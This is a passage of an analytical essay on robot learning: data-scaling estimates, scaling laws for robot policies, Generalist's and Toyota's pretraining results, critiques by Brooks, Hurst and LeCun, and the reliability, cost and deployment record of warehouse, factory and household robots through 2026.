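A robot needs recordings that combine video with motion commands. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. He writes that at that rate, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

The estimate assumes that collection never speeds up. It also ignores web data, although VLAs start from networks already trained on it, and π0.5 picked out unfamiliar objects more often because of it. The most doubtful assumption is that a robot needs as many years of recordings as a language model needs years of reading. A ten-year-old who can clear a table has been awake for less than 60,000 hours, or under seven years. As Moravec pointed out, evolution gave the child a head start, but nobody knows how many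 years of recordings a robot would need to make up for it.

Ten thousand robots running around the clock would log 100,000 years of data in ten years, or in twelve years at 20 hours a day. At 20 hours a day, they would need only two and a half days to match the half-million hours that the start-up Generalist had collected by April 2026. The difference comes entirely from the choice of target, and neither target is an estimate of how much data a robot needs to work in a home. Goldberg's 100,000 years is the amount of data that made language models fluent, while Generalist's total is what one company had when its robots became good at a few tasks.

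Hours are a poor measure of training data in any case. If the world's five million industrial robots work eight hours a day, they accumulate 100,000 robot-years of operation about every three weeks. Goldberg notes that companies save little of this data, partly because the robots do nearly the same thing all day.

Collection has also sped up since Goldberg wrote. In November 2025 Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 60 years' worth per year. At that rate, reaching Goldberg's target would take about 1,700 years, but it would take only about eleven if the rate doubled every year.

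### Goldberg's remedy

Goldberg accepts Sutton's argument that learning will eventually win, and he expects general-purpose robots to become common at some point, but he disagrees with the optimists about when. The Robot Report contrasts him with Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who believe the approach behind chatbots will give humanoids the skills of surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years.

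He proposes to collect the missing data from robots doing commercial work. Customers will only buy reliable robots, so he would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering: inverse kinematics, motion planning, and other methods that engineers can test and fix one module at a time. Working robots would then record data that improves them, and the improved robots could take on related jobs. Collecting 100,000 years of data in a decade would take ten thousand robots working constantly, and he would use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough for customers to want that many.

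Goldberg's examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes package-sorting machines. Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about seven seconds per package, or 520 an hour. Goldberg says the robots drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. If "a few" means three, the robots succeed 99.4% of the time.

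Ambi's record is good evidence that engineering can get robots into paid work early, but weaker evidence that the data will lead to a general-purpose robot. The packages vary, but the task and the place hardly change. Ambi has moved from sorting packages to stacking them, which Goldberg describes as a very different job, but the robots are still handling packages in a warehouse. For a general-purpose robot, the data would have to carry over to much less similar jobs, such as folding towels.

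### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as its training data, its size or the computing power behind it grows. For data, it often has this form:

$$L(D)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *D* is the amount of data, and researchers fit *D*c and α to their measurements. *L*∞ is the error that remains however much data they add. If *L*∞ is zero and α is 0.5, four times the data halves the error, and a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that language models follow laws of this kind, which lets companies use the results of small models to predict how good a large one will be.

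*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University, was an early attempt to find such a law for robots in the real world. Each policy did a single task, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug or putting a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The researchers trained policies on data from between 1 and 32 places, with a different object in each, and tested them in new places with new objects. Testers gave points for each step, and a perfect performance scored 1.

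The distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects. With 32 pairs of place and object, the mouse task scored about 0.93, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. These figures imply an α slightly above 0.5. If the curve continued, a score of 0.999 would take roughly 100,000 pairs. The curve may well flatten before then, but the fit could not show this because it left out *L*∞, which six points per curve were too few to estimate.

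Extra demonstrations from the same places soon stopped helping. In one experiment with 64 objects in 16 places, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had 6,400. They recommend 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places. Using this method, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in eight new places. A second year of recordings in the same kitchen might therefore add almost nothing, even though it would increase the number of robot-years.

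The researchers did not test whether a policy can do a task it has never practised. They expected that ability to require data from thousands of tasks.

### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist has since collected data on that scale. Its November 2025 company announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained versions on different amounts of this data, then fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks. The error fell with more data along a power law, again without the term *L*∞.

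The error in this law is the difference between the action the model predicts and the action in the recording. The Tsinghua team found that this kind of error often does not correlate with how well a robot performs. In Generalist's blind tests on real robots, more pretraining led to higher success rates. But its formula predicts the error, so nobody can use it to calculate how much data would raise a robot's success rate from 90% to 99%.

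Model size also mattered, as versions with one billion weights stopped improving early while those with six or seven billion kept getting better. In another comparison, the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the volume. One section of the announcement is nevertheless titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had trained on over half a million hours. The company gives success rates for three tasks:

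| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The widely quoted rise from 64% to 99% thus matches the average of three tasks that the company selected. Generalist acknowledges that it did not reach such rates on some other tasks. The rise from 19% to 64% can be attributed to pretraining, since both versions have the same design. The rise from 64% to 99% has several possible causes, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, better training methods, reinforcement learning and human guidance.

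Each GEN-1 result needed only about one hour of robot data. The pretraining data contained no robots, so the model had to learn both the task and the robot from that hour. If others outside the company can reproduce these figures, the main benefit of a huge general dataset may be that each new task needs very little additional data.

The next model, GEN-1.5, reduced the data requirement further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports an average success rate of 83% on ten simple tasks after brief training on five minutes of data per task. When the company instead added one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds to the model's input, without changing its weights, the model succeeded 59% of the time. The announcement gives no result for playing back the demonstration, which accounted for most of the benefit in Park and colleagues' simulated trials.

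### The Toyota comparison

The most careful independent check on pretraining is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The institute's LBM team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own recordings of more than 500 tasks. The team then fine-tuned copies of the model on individual tasks and compared them with policies of the same design trained from scratch on a single task.

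The comparison covered 1,800 trials on real robots and, by the institute's count, 47,000 in simulation. The people who ran the real trials didn't know which policy they were testing. They tested the policies in random order and used an image overlay to return each object to the same starting position. They ran each policy 50 times on each task, far more than the usual ten.

The pretrained models did better on average than the single-task policies, on tasks from the pretraining data and on new ones such as setting a breakfast table. In simulation, they needed less than 30% as much task-specific data to match the single-task policies. In the real-world breakfast task, a pretrained model given 15% of the demonstrations got further than a single-task policy given all of them.

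Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. The pretrained models did clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 when the team altered things like lighting, textures and camera positions. More varied pretraining data also helped. With little task-specific data, progress through the new tasks rose each time the team expanded the pretraining data, from a quarter of its own tasks to half, then all, and finally all plus public recordings of other robots.

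However, without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was no better on average than the single-task policies, and in the ordinary real-world trials it was worse. The LBM team later found an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may partly explain this. The team deliberately made the tasks difficult to expose differences between the policies, so the trials are better evidence of what pretraining adds than of how reliable robots are.

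In a follow-up, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 policies on different data mixtures to see which kinds of data are worth adding. Questions and answers about images, written descriptions of what a robot or person is doing, and recordings of other robots each improved performance on new tasks and under changed conditions, but none made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks under familiar conditions. Broader data may therefore do little for a factory that wants one job done more reliably.

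### Where the data come from

Goldberg compares teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's every movement, to puppetry. It produces an exact record of the robot's joint movements and camera images, but an hour of work yields at most an hour of data. According to Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists or anything at its fingertips, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and work with a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, but a policy that learns by copying these recordings has the same limits.

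People can work faster if they do the task themselves while wearing or holding the sensors. Generalist uses "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that record small movements and images. They need no robot, so a company can send them to thousands of workplaces. The Tsinghua researchers' hand-held gripper worked similarly, but they had to discard about 10% of their recordings. Its position tracking can also fail where the camera sees too few distinct features. Pincers have only two fingers, so the data contain nothing about how people use the other three.

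Ordinary video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of the data gap he describes. But the videos are two-dimensional, and software cannot recover the positions of fingers and objects precisely enough for training. Companies that film their own workers get clearer views. Brooks cites a report that Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick up objects.

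Lin and colleagues tried two ways of using such video. When a language model described the motions in words, the robot got better at new tasks and at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. When software compressed the motions into numerical codes, the codes helped only if robot data were scarce, and the benefit faded as the researchers added more robot data. So video of people seems good for teaching a robot what people do with objects, but it hasn't yet replaced robot data as a source of exact movements. DreamZero's gains from twelve minutes of human video are a hint that video generators may learn more from such video.

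Simulation can produce almost any number of hours of training data. Figure trained its balance network in over 200,000 parallel simulations, which even at normal speed would together log 100,000 years in six months. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, explained in a 2025 post on X why this has not produced a household robot. He wrote that it is much easier to train a "blind gymnast" than a robot that sees and handles things. A robot that does flips needs a good model of its own body and the floor, which simulators provide, but it has no awareness of its surroundings and would crash into a wall placed in front of it. A robot that cooks needs realistic images and an accurate simulation of everything it touches.

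Contact is the hardest part to simulate. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic differences in the surface. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries the glass or drops it. A robot can therefore learn the wrong grip from a simulation that looks perfect.

GEN-1.5 partly avoids this problem. Its pretraining included no simulation, but on some tasks Generalist could show it a simulated demonstration, and a real robot then did the task. The demonstration only had to show what to do, since the model had already learned from real recordings how objects behave.

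Robots at work produce the most realistic data, including the mistakes that matter to customers. Goldberg concedes that relying on this data is circular, because general-purpose robots would record the widest range of tasks but do not exist yet. Existing robots mostly record the narrow work they can already do.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, and that more of it won't make humanoids dexterous. One of his reasons is that human dexterity depends on touch. A fingertip has about 1,000 sensors for light pressure, and the whole hand has about 17,000. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long.

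The second part is that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded by learning from data that people had already put into a suitable form. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and recordings made only with cameras leave it out completely.

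In terms of the scaling law, Brooks is claiming that *L*∞ is large for dexterous tasks. Suppose some jars need a light grip and others a firm one, but they all look identical on camera. A policy that has only images must guess which grip to use, and a million more recordings will not improve its guesses.

The best reply is that cameras and joint sensors often reveal more than one might expect. A slipping jar moves in the image, and a motor that stops short of its target has met resistance. GEN-1.5 could open jars and zippers after minimal training, though Generalist doesn't specify whether its sensors measure touch. The numbed woman eventually lit her match, and she hadn't had years of practice with numb fingers, as a robot in effect has. If an operator can do a task through cameras alone, the task doesn't strictly require touch.

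This reply works for towels and boxes. It is less convincing for tasks that operators also find slow or impossible without touch, and for work that would be unprofitable if it took four times as long. Developers can also accept Brooks's point and add touch sensing. The fingertips of Figure's humanoid already supply data to its networks. Brooks himself praises an MIT device in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand mounted beside it, which records touch while the person feels forces at the finger joints. If such devices become cheap, his argument becomes a reason to collect different data rather than a reason not to learn from data.

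### Hurst on the body

Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has long stressed a limit in the hardware itself. In his 2008 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, he argued that running robots need physical springs because software that controls a motor cannot imitate a spring well enough. One reason is that gears magnify a motor's resistance to being moved. A 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning part by 10,000 at the joint, so when the foot hits the ground, the impact is over before the motor can give way.

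The thesis was about legs and predates today's learned policies, but its reasoning applies to them too. A policy can only choose among the movements its robot can make, and more training data cannot change physical properties such as the stiffness of the robot's hand.

Teleoperation is the best reply to Hurst's objection, at least for household chores. The operators who competed with π0.7 at folding shirts usually succeeded with simple two-jawed grippers, so the hardware was evidently good enough. If a person can do a chore through a robot that can't do it alone, better control could enable the robot to do it. The objection matters most for chores that the operator can't do through the robot either.

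### LeCun on prediction

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that copying actions is the right way to learn. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, and that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Generalist's dataset is already about thirty times as long as the four-year-old's waking life. LeCun concludes that people must learn more efficiently, by building an internal model that predicts what will happen and using it to plan. In 2025 he said that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be generally useful.

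His own research offers some support. V-JEPA 2, which his colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned to predict from more than a million hours of video. It predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of every pixel, since most pixels don't matter for the task. After training on just 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no data from. But these tasks were much simpler than making a bed.

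Those who favour more data can answer that prediction and scale are compatible. DreamZero learns to predict video and actions together, and V-JEPA 2 needed a million hours of video. They can also point out that the need for task-specific data has fallen quickly, from about an hour for GEN-1 to a few minutes for GEN-1.5, though at lower success rates and on simpler tasks. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours also has some sixteen years of other experience, which is a kind of pretraining. LeCun could still be right that today's methods use such experience wastefully, in which case a better method would shrink the data gap by reducing how much data a robot needs.

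## Reliability, speed and cost in paid work

Even a 99% success rate can be too low for paid work, because customers bear the cost of the robot's failures. A household robot that needs fifty steps to clear a kitchen, and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, will clear it in only about 61% of attempts if failures are independent and it corrects none of them. A warehouse robot that makes 1,200 picks in an eight-hour shift, one every 24 seconds, will fail about 12 times per shift at a 99% success rate and about once at 99.9%.

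### Retries and remote helpers

A robot that notices a failed step can try again. Suppose it succeeds at a step with probability *p*, notices a failure with probability *d*, and then gets one more try with the same chance of success. Its success rate for the step becomes

$$q=p+(1-p)\,d\,p$$

and its success rate for fifty steps is *q*⁵⁰:

| Success per try | No retry | Notices half of its failures | Notices nine in ten |
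|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

When each try succeeds 99% of the time, noticing more failures helps far more than allowing extra tries. If the robot notices nine failures in ten, unlimited tries still leave it at 95%, because it never notices most of the failures that remain. The formula also assumes that a failed try does no damage, which is wrong when the robot drops a glass. It further assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first, but a mug with an awkward handle may slip out of the gripper every time.

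A remote helper can deal with such cases. Suppose each call takes two minutes and the helper earns $25 an hour. At 99%, the warehouse robot needs 24 minutes of help per shift, which costs $10, and one person could look after at most 20 robots. At 95%, it needs two hours, which costs $50, and one person could look after only four. In practice, one person could look after fewer robots than this, because several sometimes need help at once and have to wait.

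According to ABI Research's *Backflipping Robots and the Fevered Dream of Generalist Robotics* (2026), start-ups that sell warehouse robots often have to promise customers this kind of backup. The Hindustan Times reports that some companies employ people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots, and that remote operation may be enough to make some robots profitable even if they are not autonomous.

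### Epoch AI's ratings

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks for Epoch AI by how well the best autonomous robot could do them. They used five stages:

| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown single skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
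| Validated in the lab: most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot: real work in a limited area or role | | | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production: proven economic value | Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | | Manoeuvre underwater |

Navigation is the most advanced robot skill, as self-driving taxis also suggest, because small errors in position rarely matter. Warehouse picking robots are already in commercial use because the task is simple and companies can design the building around the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that these robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

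Household tasks require both precision and constant adaptation. No robot had taken a full bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut. The best dishwasher demonstration did not include knives and forks. In the demonstration closest to furniture assembly, a robot held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

The ratings also depend on how Epoch defined each task. The furniture robot has to build a model it never trained on, and the cooking robot has to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. The picking robot only has to work in one warehouse. So the table compares some very demanding tasks with some modest ones.

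There has been progress since February, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The earlier evidence for Figure's package sorting was a one-hour video in which the robot was about four times slower than a worker. In May the company streamed about 200 hours of the work, in which its robots sorted 249,560 parcels, or about 1,250 an hour, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü* (2026). But Figure ran the trial itself, and the task would reach the pilot stage only if the robots did it for a customer. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss start-up, says its two-armed robot cell reached 98% reliability at handling cables for an electronics manufacturer, after five other start-ups had missed the manufacturer's targets. Handling cables inside a cramped PC case is harder. Figure's Helix 2.5 shows progress on tidying, but at 56% it is far from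 a product.

### Robots in warehouses, laundries and factories

Amazon's Vulcan is a nearly stationary arm that picks goods from storage shelves and puts others away, from hard books to bags of Skittles. It works at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Amazon runs it in an area without people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container first. Rivière and Denain estimate Stretch's price at $300,000 to $500,000.

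The best evidence for laundry comes from DYNA Robotics. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, or 22 a day, but a worker can refold a towel in seconds, so 99% is good enough here. In a separate 24-hour run, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins without help and succeeded 99.4% of the time. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's, which is hard to reconcile with one napkin every 100 seconds unless the fold was elaborate. Towels and napkins are also much more uniform than a family's clothes.

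Figure's previous humanoid, Figure 02, placed sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. According to Market Business News, BMW reports that the robots placed more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months, or one part every 50 seconds. Pravda.ru relays Figure's claims that they worked ten-hour weekday shifts and placed more than 99% of parts successfully. At exactly 99%, they would misplace about seven parts per shift. But 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, and ten months contain about 215 weekdays, so the robots worked little more than half of the available time.

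BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's 5G coverage to use the humanoid in place of a worker. Figure has since retired the model. In June BMW announced a project in which the model's successor, Figure 03, is to take unsorted parts and put them on carts in the order needed for assembly (Genbeta, *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*, 2026).

Agility Robotics went public in November 2026, so its accounts are public. Its two-legged robot Digit moves plastic bins in warehouses and, by the company's count, has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine facilities. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that Agility had revenue of about $1.78 million in 2025 and lost $138.1 million. About 64% of that revenue came from related parties, and more than half reportedly came from the sale of five robots to one of Agility's investors.

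In the first half of 2026 Agility sold no robots and took in $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Seven warehouse workers on $25 an hour would have earned slightly more in the same six months. Its flagship customer had three robots. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, with delivery starting in 2027. The order comes from a single related party and depends on the robots meeting agreed specifications.

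Южаков (2026), the founder of the Russian robot maker Promobot, reports that the Chinese company Galbot has put robots into pharmacies in more than two dozen cities and claims a picking success rate above 95%. A journalist from Understanding AI (2026) watched one in May take boxes off a shelf and drop them into a chute for couriers. It needed about 40 seconds per item, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new product, which the company said took five minutes. At 40 seconds per item and a 95% success rate, the robot would fail 36 times in an eight-hour shift. Some customers could get the wrong medicine unless staff or a barcode scanner caught the mistakes.

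### Robots in homes

In late July 2026, Tau Robotics began offering humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, compared with an average of about $85 for a human cleaner, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* (2026). The robots vacuum, mop and wipe surfaces. They can also make beds, load dishwashers and scrub toilets with an operator's help. One customer found his robot fairly good at spraying and wiping a surface but less effective on the bathtub.

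A trained person controls each of Tau's robots together with AI software and watches its cameras for the whole visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Tau had eight humanoids at the time and used most of them for development. An adult has to stay home throughout the visit, and the service excludes outdoor work and tasks involving medication or cash, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

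In early December, the service was still open only to selected applicants, and a person was operating every robot (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). Tau usually sends two robots per visit. If $30 pays for both, each hour of an operator's work brings in $15, which also has to cover the robots and the minivan. The Hindustan Times gives a price of $60, perhaps for the pair, which would still bring in only $30 per hour of an operator's work.

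Tau probably accepts such prices because it wants the recordings. It trains its models on video from customers' homes and doesn't let customers opt out. A competitor, Asimov, sends human cleaners who wear sensors, and doesn't charge for the first three hours. These companies evidently consider the recordings from a new home worth a good part of a cleaner's day.

1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) announced in April that customers had ordered more than 10,000 in five days, that its California factory could build that many in a year, and that the first would reach customers in 2026. In November, SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* still described the first owners in the future tense. They will get a robot that can do only basic chores on its own. For anything else, they book a session in which a 1X employee steers it using a virtual-reality headset.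 In an early trial for journalists, a person controlled every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

### What buyers do with humanoids

Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). They shipped at least 16,000 more in the third quarter, and Counterpoint expects the year's total to exceed 50,000.

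Most of them do no ordinary work. 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026) breaks down Counterpoint's total for the first half:

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | 13,000 or more |
| Guiding and informing visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter. Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse robots as at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), although Galbot's pharmacies had moved from trials to daily operation.

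Counts differ between research firms. IDC counted nearly 25,000 robots in the first half, but it attributed only 8,600 to Agibot, the largest maker, and 400 to Galbot, while Counterpoint attributed 9,700 and over 1,100 to them. IDC's ten largest makers, listed in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026), account for only about 17,300 robots, so more than 7,000 must have come from smaller companies. Counterpoint's five largest makers alone had 86% of the market, so the two firms probably disagree about which machines are humanoids.

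Shipment figures are also a poor measure of how many robots are working. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand did any work, according to Nexithon Technologies. Demand from the Chinese state inflates the figures too. Южаков reports that public bodies in China spent at least $230 million on robots, training systems and demonstration projects in the first half of 2026. IDC valued worldwide humanoid sales in that period at about $740 million.

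### Speed, memory and planning

Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they don't regard speed as the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours make up for slowness only to a point. In 20 hours, a robot that is 2.5 times slower than a person does eight hours' worth of human work, and one that is four times slower, like Figure's robot in the one-hour package video, does five. The argument works better in a home, where it matters little if the laundry takes all afternoon.

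Long jobs also require a robot to remember what it has done. A chatbot can keep a whole conversation in its input, but a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day. One recent Physical Intelligence model compresses its earlier observations into text, which lets it remember up to 15 minutes, a twelfth of a three-hour cleaning job. The text can record that the robot has wiped the counter but may omit exactly where it left the cloth.

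Théophile Gervet, the president of the start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that this doesn't worry him. He thinks robotics companies should concentrate on tasks that take five to ten minutes, and he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-range planning. The experiments with GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 give this division of labour some support. But people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. A person who opens a cabinet and finds a loose hinge will fix it before loading the shelves. A planning model that receives only a report that the cabinet is open can't add the repair to its plan.

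Robots still struggle with even short sequences of actions. In January Benjie Holson published a second list of challenges for robots. He called two of them, taking out the trash and frying an egg, long-horizon, though neither takes a person more than five minutes. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any challenge on the list.

### Heat, wear and falls

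Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, overheats when it works hard. According to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a G1 could once carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it needed 30 to 60 minutes to cool. It now works for 5 to 15 minutes and then rests for 10, so it works between a third and three fifths of the time. Unitree builds cheap machines, and more expensive ones may have less trouble with heat.

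Battery-powered robots also have to stop to recharge. During the parcel sorting, Figure's robots took turns, each working for three or four hours before recharging. A customer who wants one position staffed around the clock therefore has to buy more than one robot.

Parts also wear out. Reflex, a New York company, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends once every three seconds for 20 hours a day reaches that number in about two years and three months. To test durability, Figure had a robot walk 560 kilometres, or 1.2 million steps, on a treadmill over nine days. The robot drew power from a cable, and the test put little strain on its hands, which do most of the work in a factory.

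A legged robot has to balance actively, so it falls if its motors stop. Some of Agility's Digit robots collapsed when they crouched but worked perfectly once they stood up again. Over thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had bent until crouching pulled a cable loose. A short demonstration would not have revealed this fault, and a better control policy would not have prevented it.

For now, Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people. 1X makes NEO light and soft, but still excludes families with young children from its testing programme. Embodied AI puts its robot on wheels, which keep it upright when the power fails but can't climb stairs.

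### General robots against specialised machines

For any known task, a general-purpose robot competes with a machine built for that task. Южаков, whose company makes robots, writes that an ordinary industrial arm is cheaper, faster and more reliable whenever the task is known in advance and repeats. ABI Research finds that robot foundation models bring only marginal efficiency gains to most factory cells that already run on written code. Factories have already automated many of the tasks that justify a large engineering effort.

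The average price of a humanoid robot fell to $29,600 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. That is about what the average industrial robot costs, although many of these humanoids are small machines for shows and laboratories. The purchase price has usually been well under half of what it costs to put a robot to work. The rest goes into setting up the task, and a general-purpose robot could reduce that expense.

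Suppose a specialised cell costs $130,000 per job, including fixtures and engineering. A general robot costs $150,000, plus a set-up cost for each job.

| | One job | Ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised cells | $130,000 | $1,300,000 |
| General robot, $5,000 set-up per job | $155,000 | $200,000 |
| General robot, $100,000 set-up per job | $250,000 | $1,150,000 |

For a single job, the specialised cell is cheaper and probably faster. For ten small jobs that each take 200 hours a year, the general robot is far cheaper if the set-up is cheap. Even at half the speed, it would need only 4,000 hours a year, and a robot that works 20 hours a day has 7,300. If each job requires months of data collection, the general robot loses most of its advantage. So cutting task-specific training from weeks to an hour, as Generalist claims for GEN-1, could matter more commercially than making the robot cheaper.

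The best reply to the price argument is that general robots would open up work that is too varied or too small to automate today. Current deployments only partly support this claim. Galbot's five minutes of training per product is short enough for a pharmacy with changing stock. Embodied AI says a human operator controls its robot at the start of each job and the robot typically takes over within a month. That could suit a factory that changes its products every year, but not one that changes them every week.

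Even within one industry, small differences in how varied the work is can determine whether robots save money. According to Podcast Pipeline (2025), which summarises an analysis by SemiAnalysis, ten robots that pick parcels do the work of 23 people, and their cost per pick falls below a person's after about a year. With the mixed goods of an online shop, eleven robots do the work of nine people and take three and a half years to break even. General robots are slowest compared with people at the most varied work, which is also where they should have the greatest advantage over specialised machines.

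Rivière and Denain make a similar calculation for homes. An American household that pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the price of a $20,000 robot in a little over two years if the robot replaced the cleaner completely. If the robot did only half the work and the household paid a person for the rest, the period would double to more than four years, not counting repairs or fees for remote help.

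## Forecasts of general-purpose robots and how earlier ones fared

A household robot that could take over all of a cleaner's work would pay for itself in a few years, but no company sells one. Forecasts of when one will arrive range from the end of 2027 to well after 2035, in large part because forecasters are predicting different events.

### What would count as arrival

Some forecasts concern a demonstration that a robot needs to get right only once. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus has a question about the first general AI system. Its criteria, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, include assembling a large model of a Ferrari from written instructions. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032, but that date isn't only about robots, because the system must also pass a long Turing test and several exams.

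Other forecasts concern a product, which has to work day after day for the people who buy it. The most demanding forecasts concern a share of physical work, such as a tenth of all house cleaning. Reaching such a share also requires factories, repair shops and millions of willing customers.

Many years can separate a robot's first demonstration from an affordable product. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) considers a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expects a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In the summer of 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet given the demonstration, because the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Figure's trial in thirty homes came a few weeks later.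 Its robots finished 56% of their chores, so it is debatable whether the trial counts as the demonstration Brooks described.

Forecasters also have to decide whether a robot counts if a person sometimes operates it remotely. Brooks has a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for cases where a promised technology seems to have arrived but people are quietly doing part of the work. For example, sales of 1X's NEO could fulfill the forecast "household robots on sale in 2026" while an employee with a headset operates it remotely for the harder chores.

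### Dates from people who build robots

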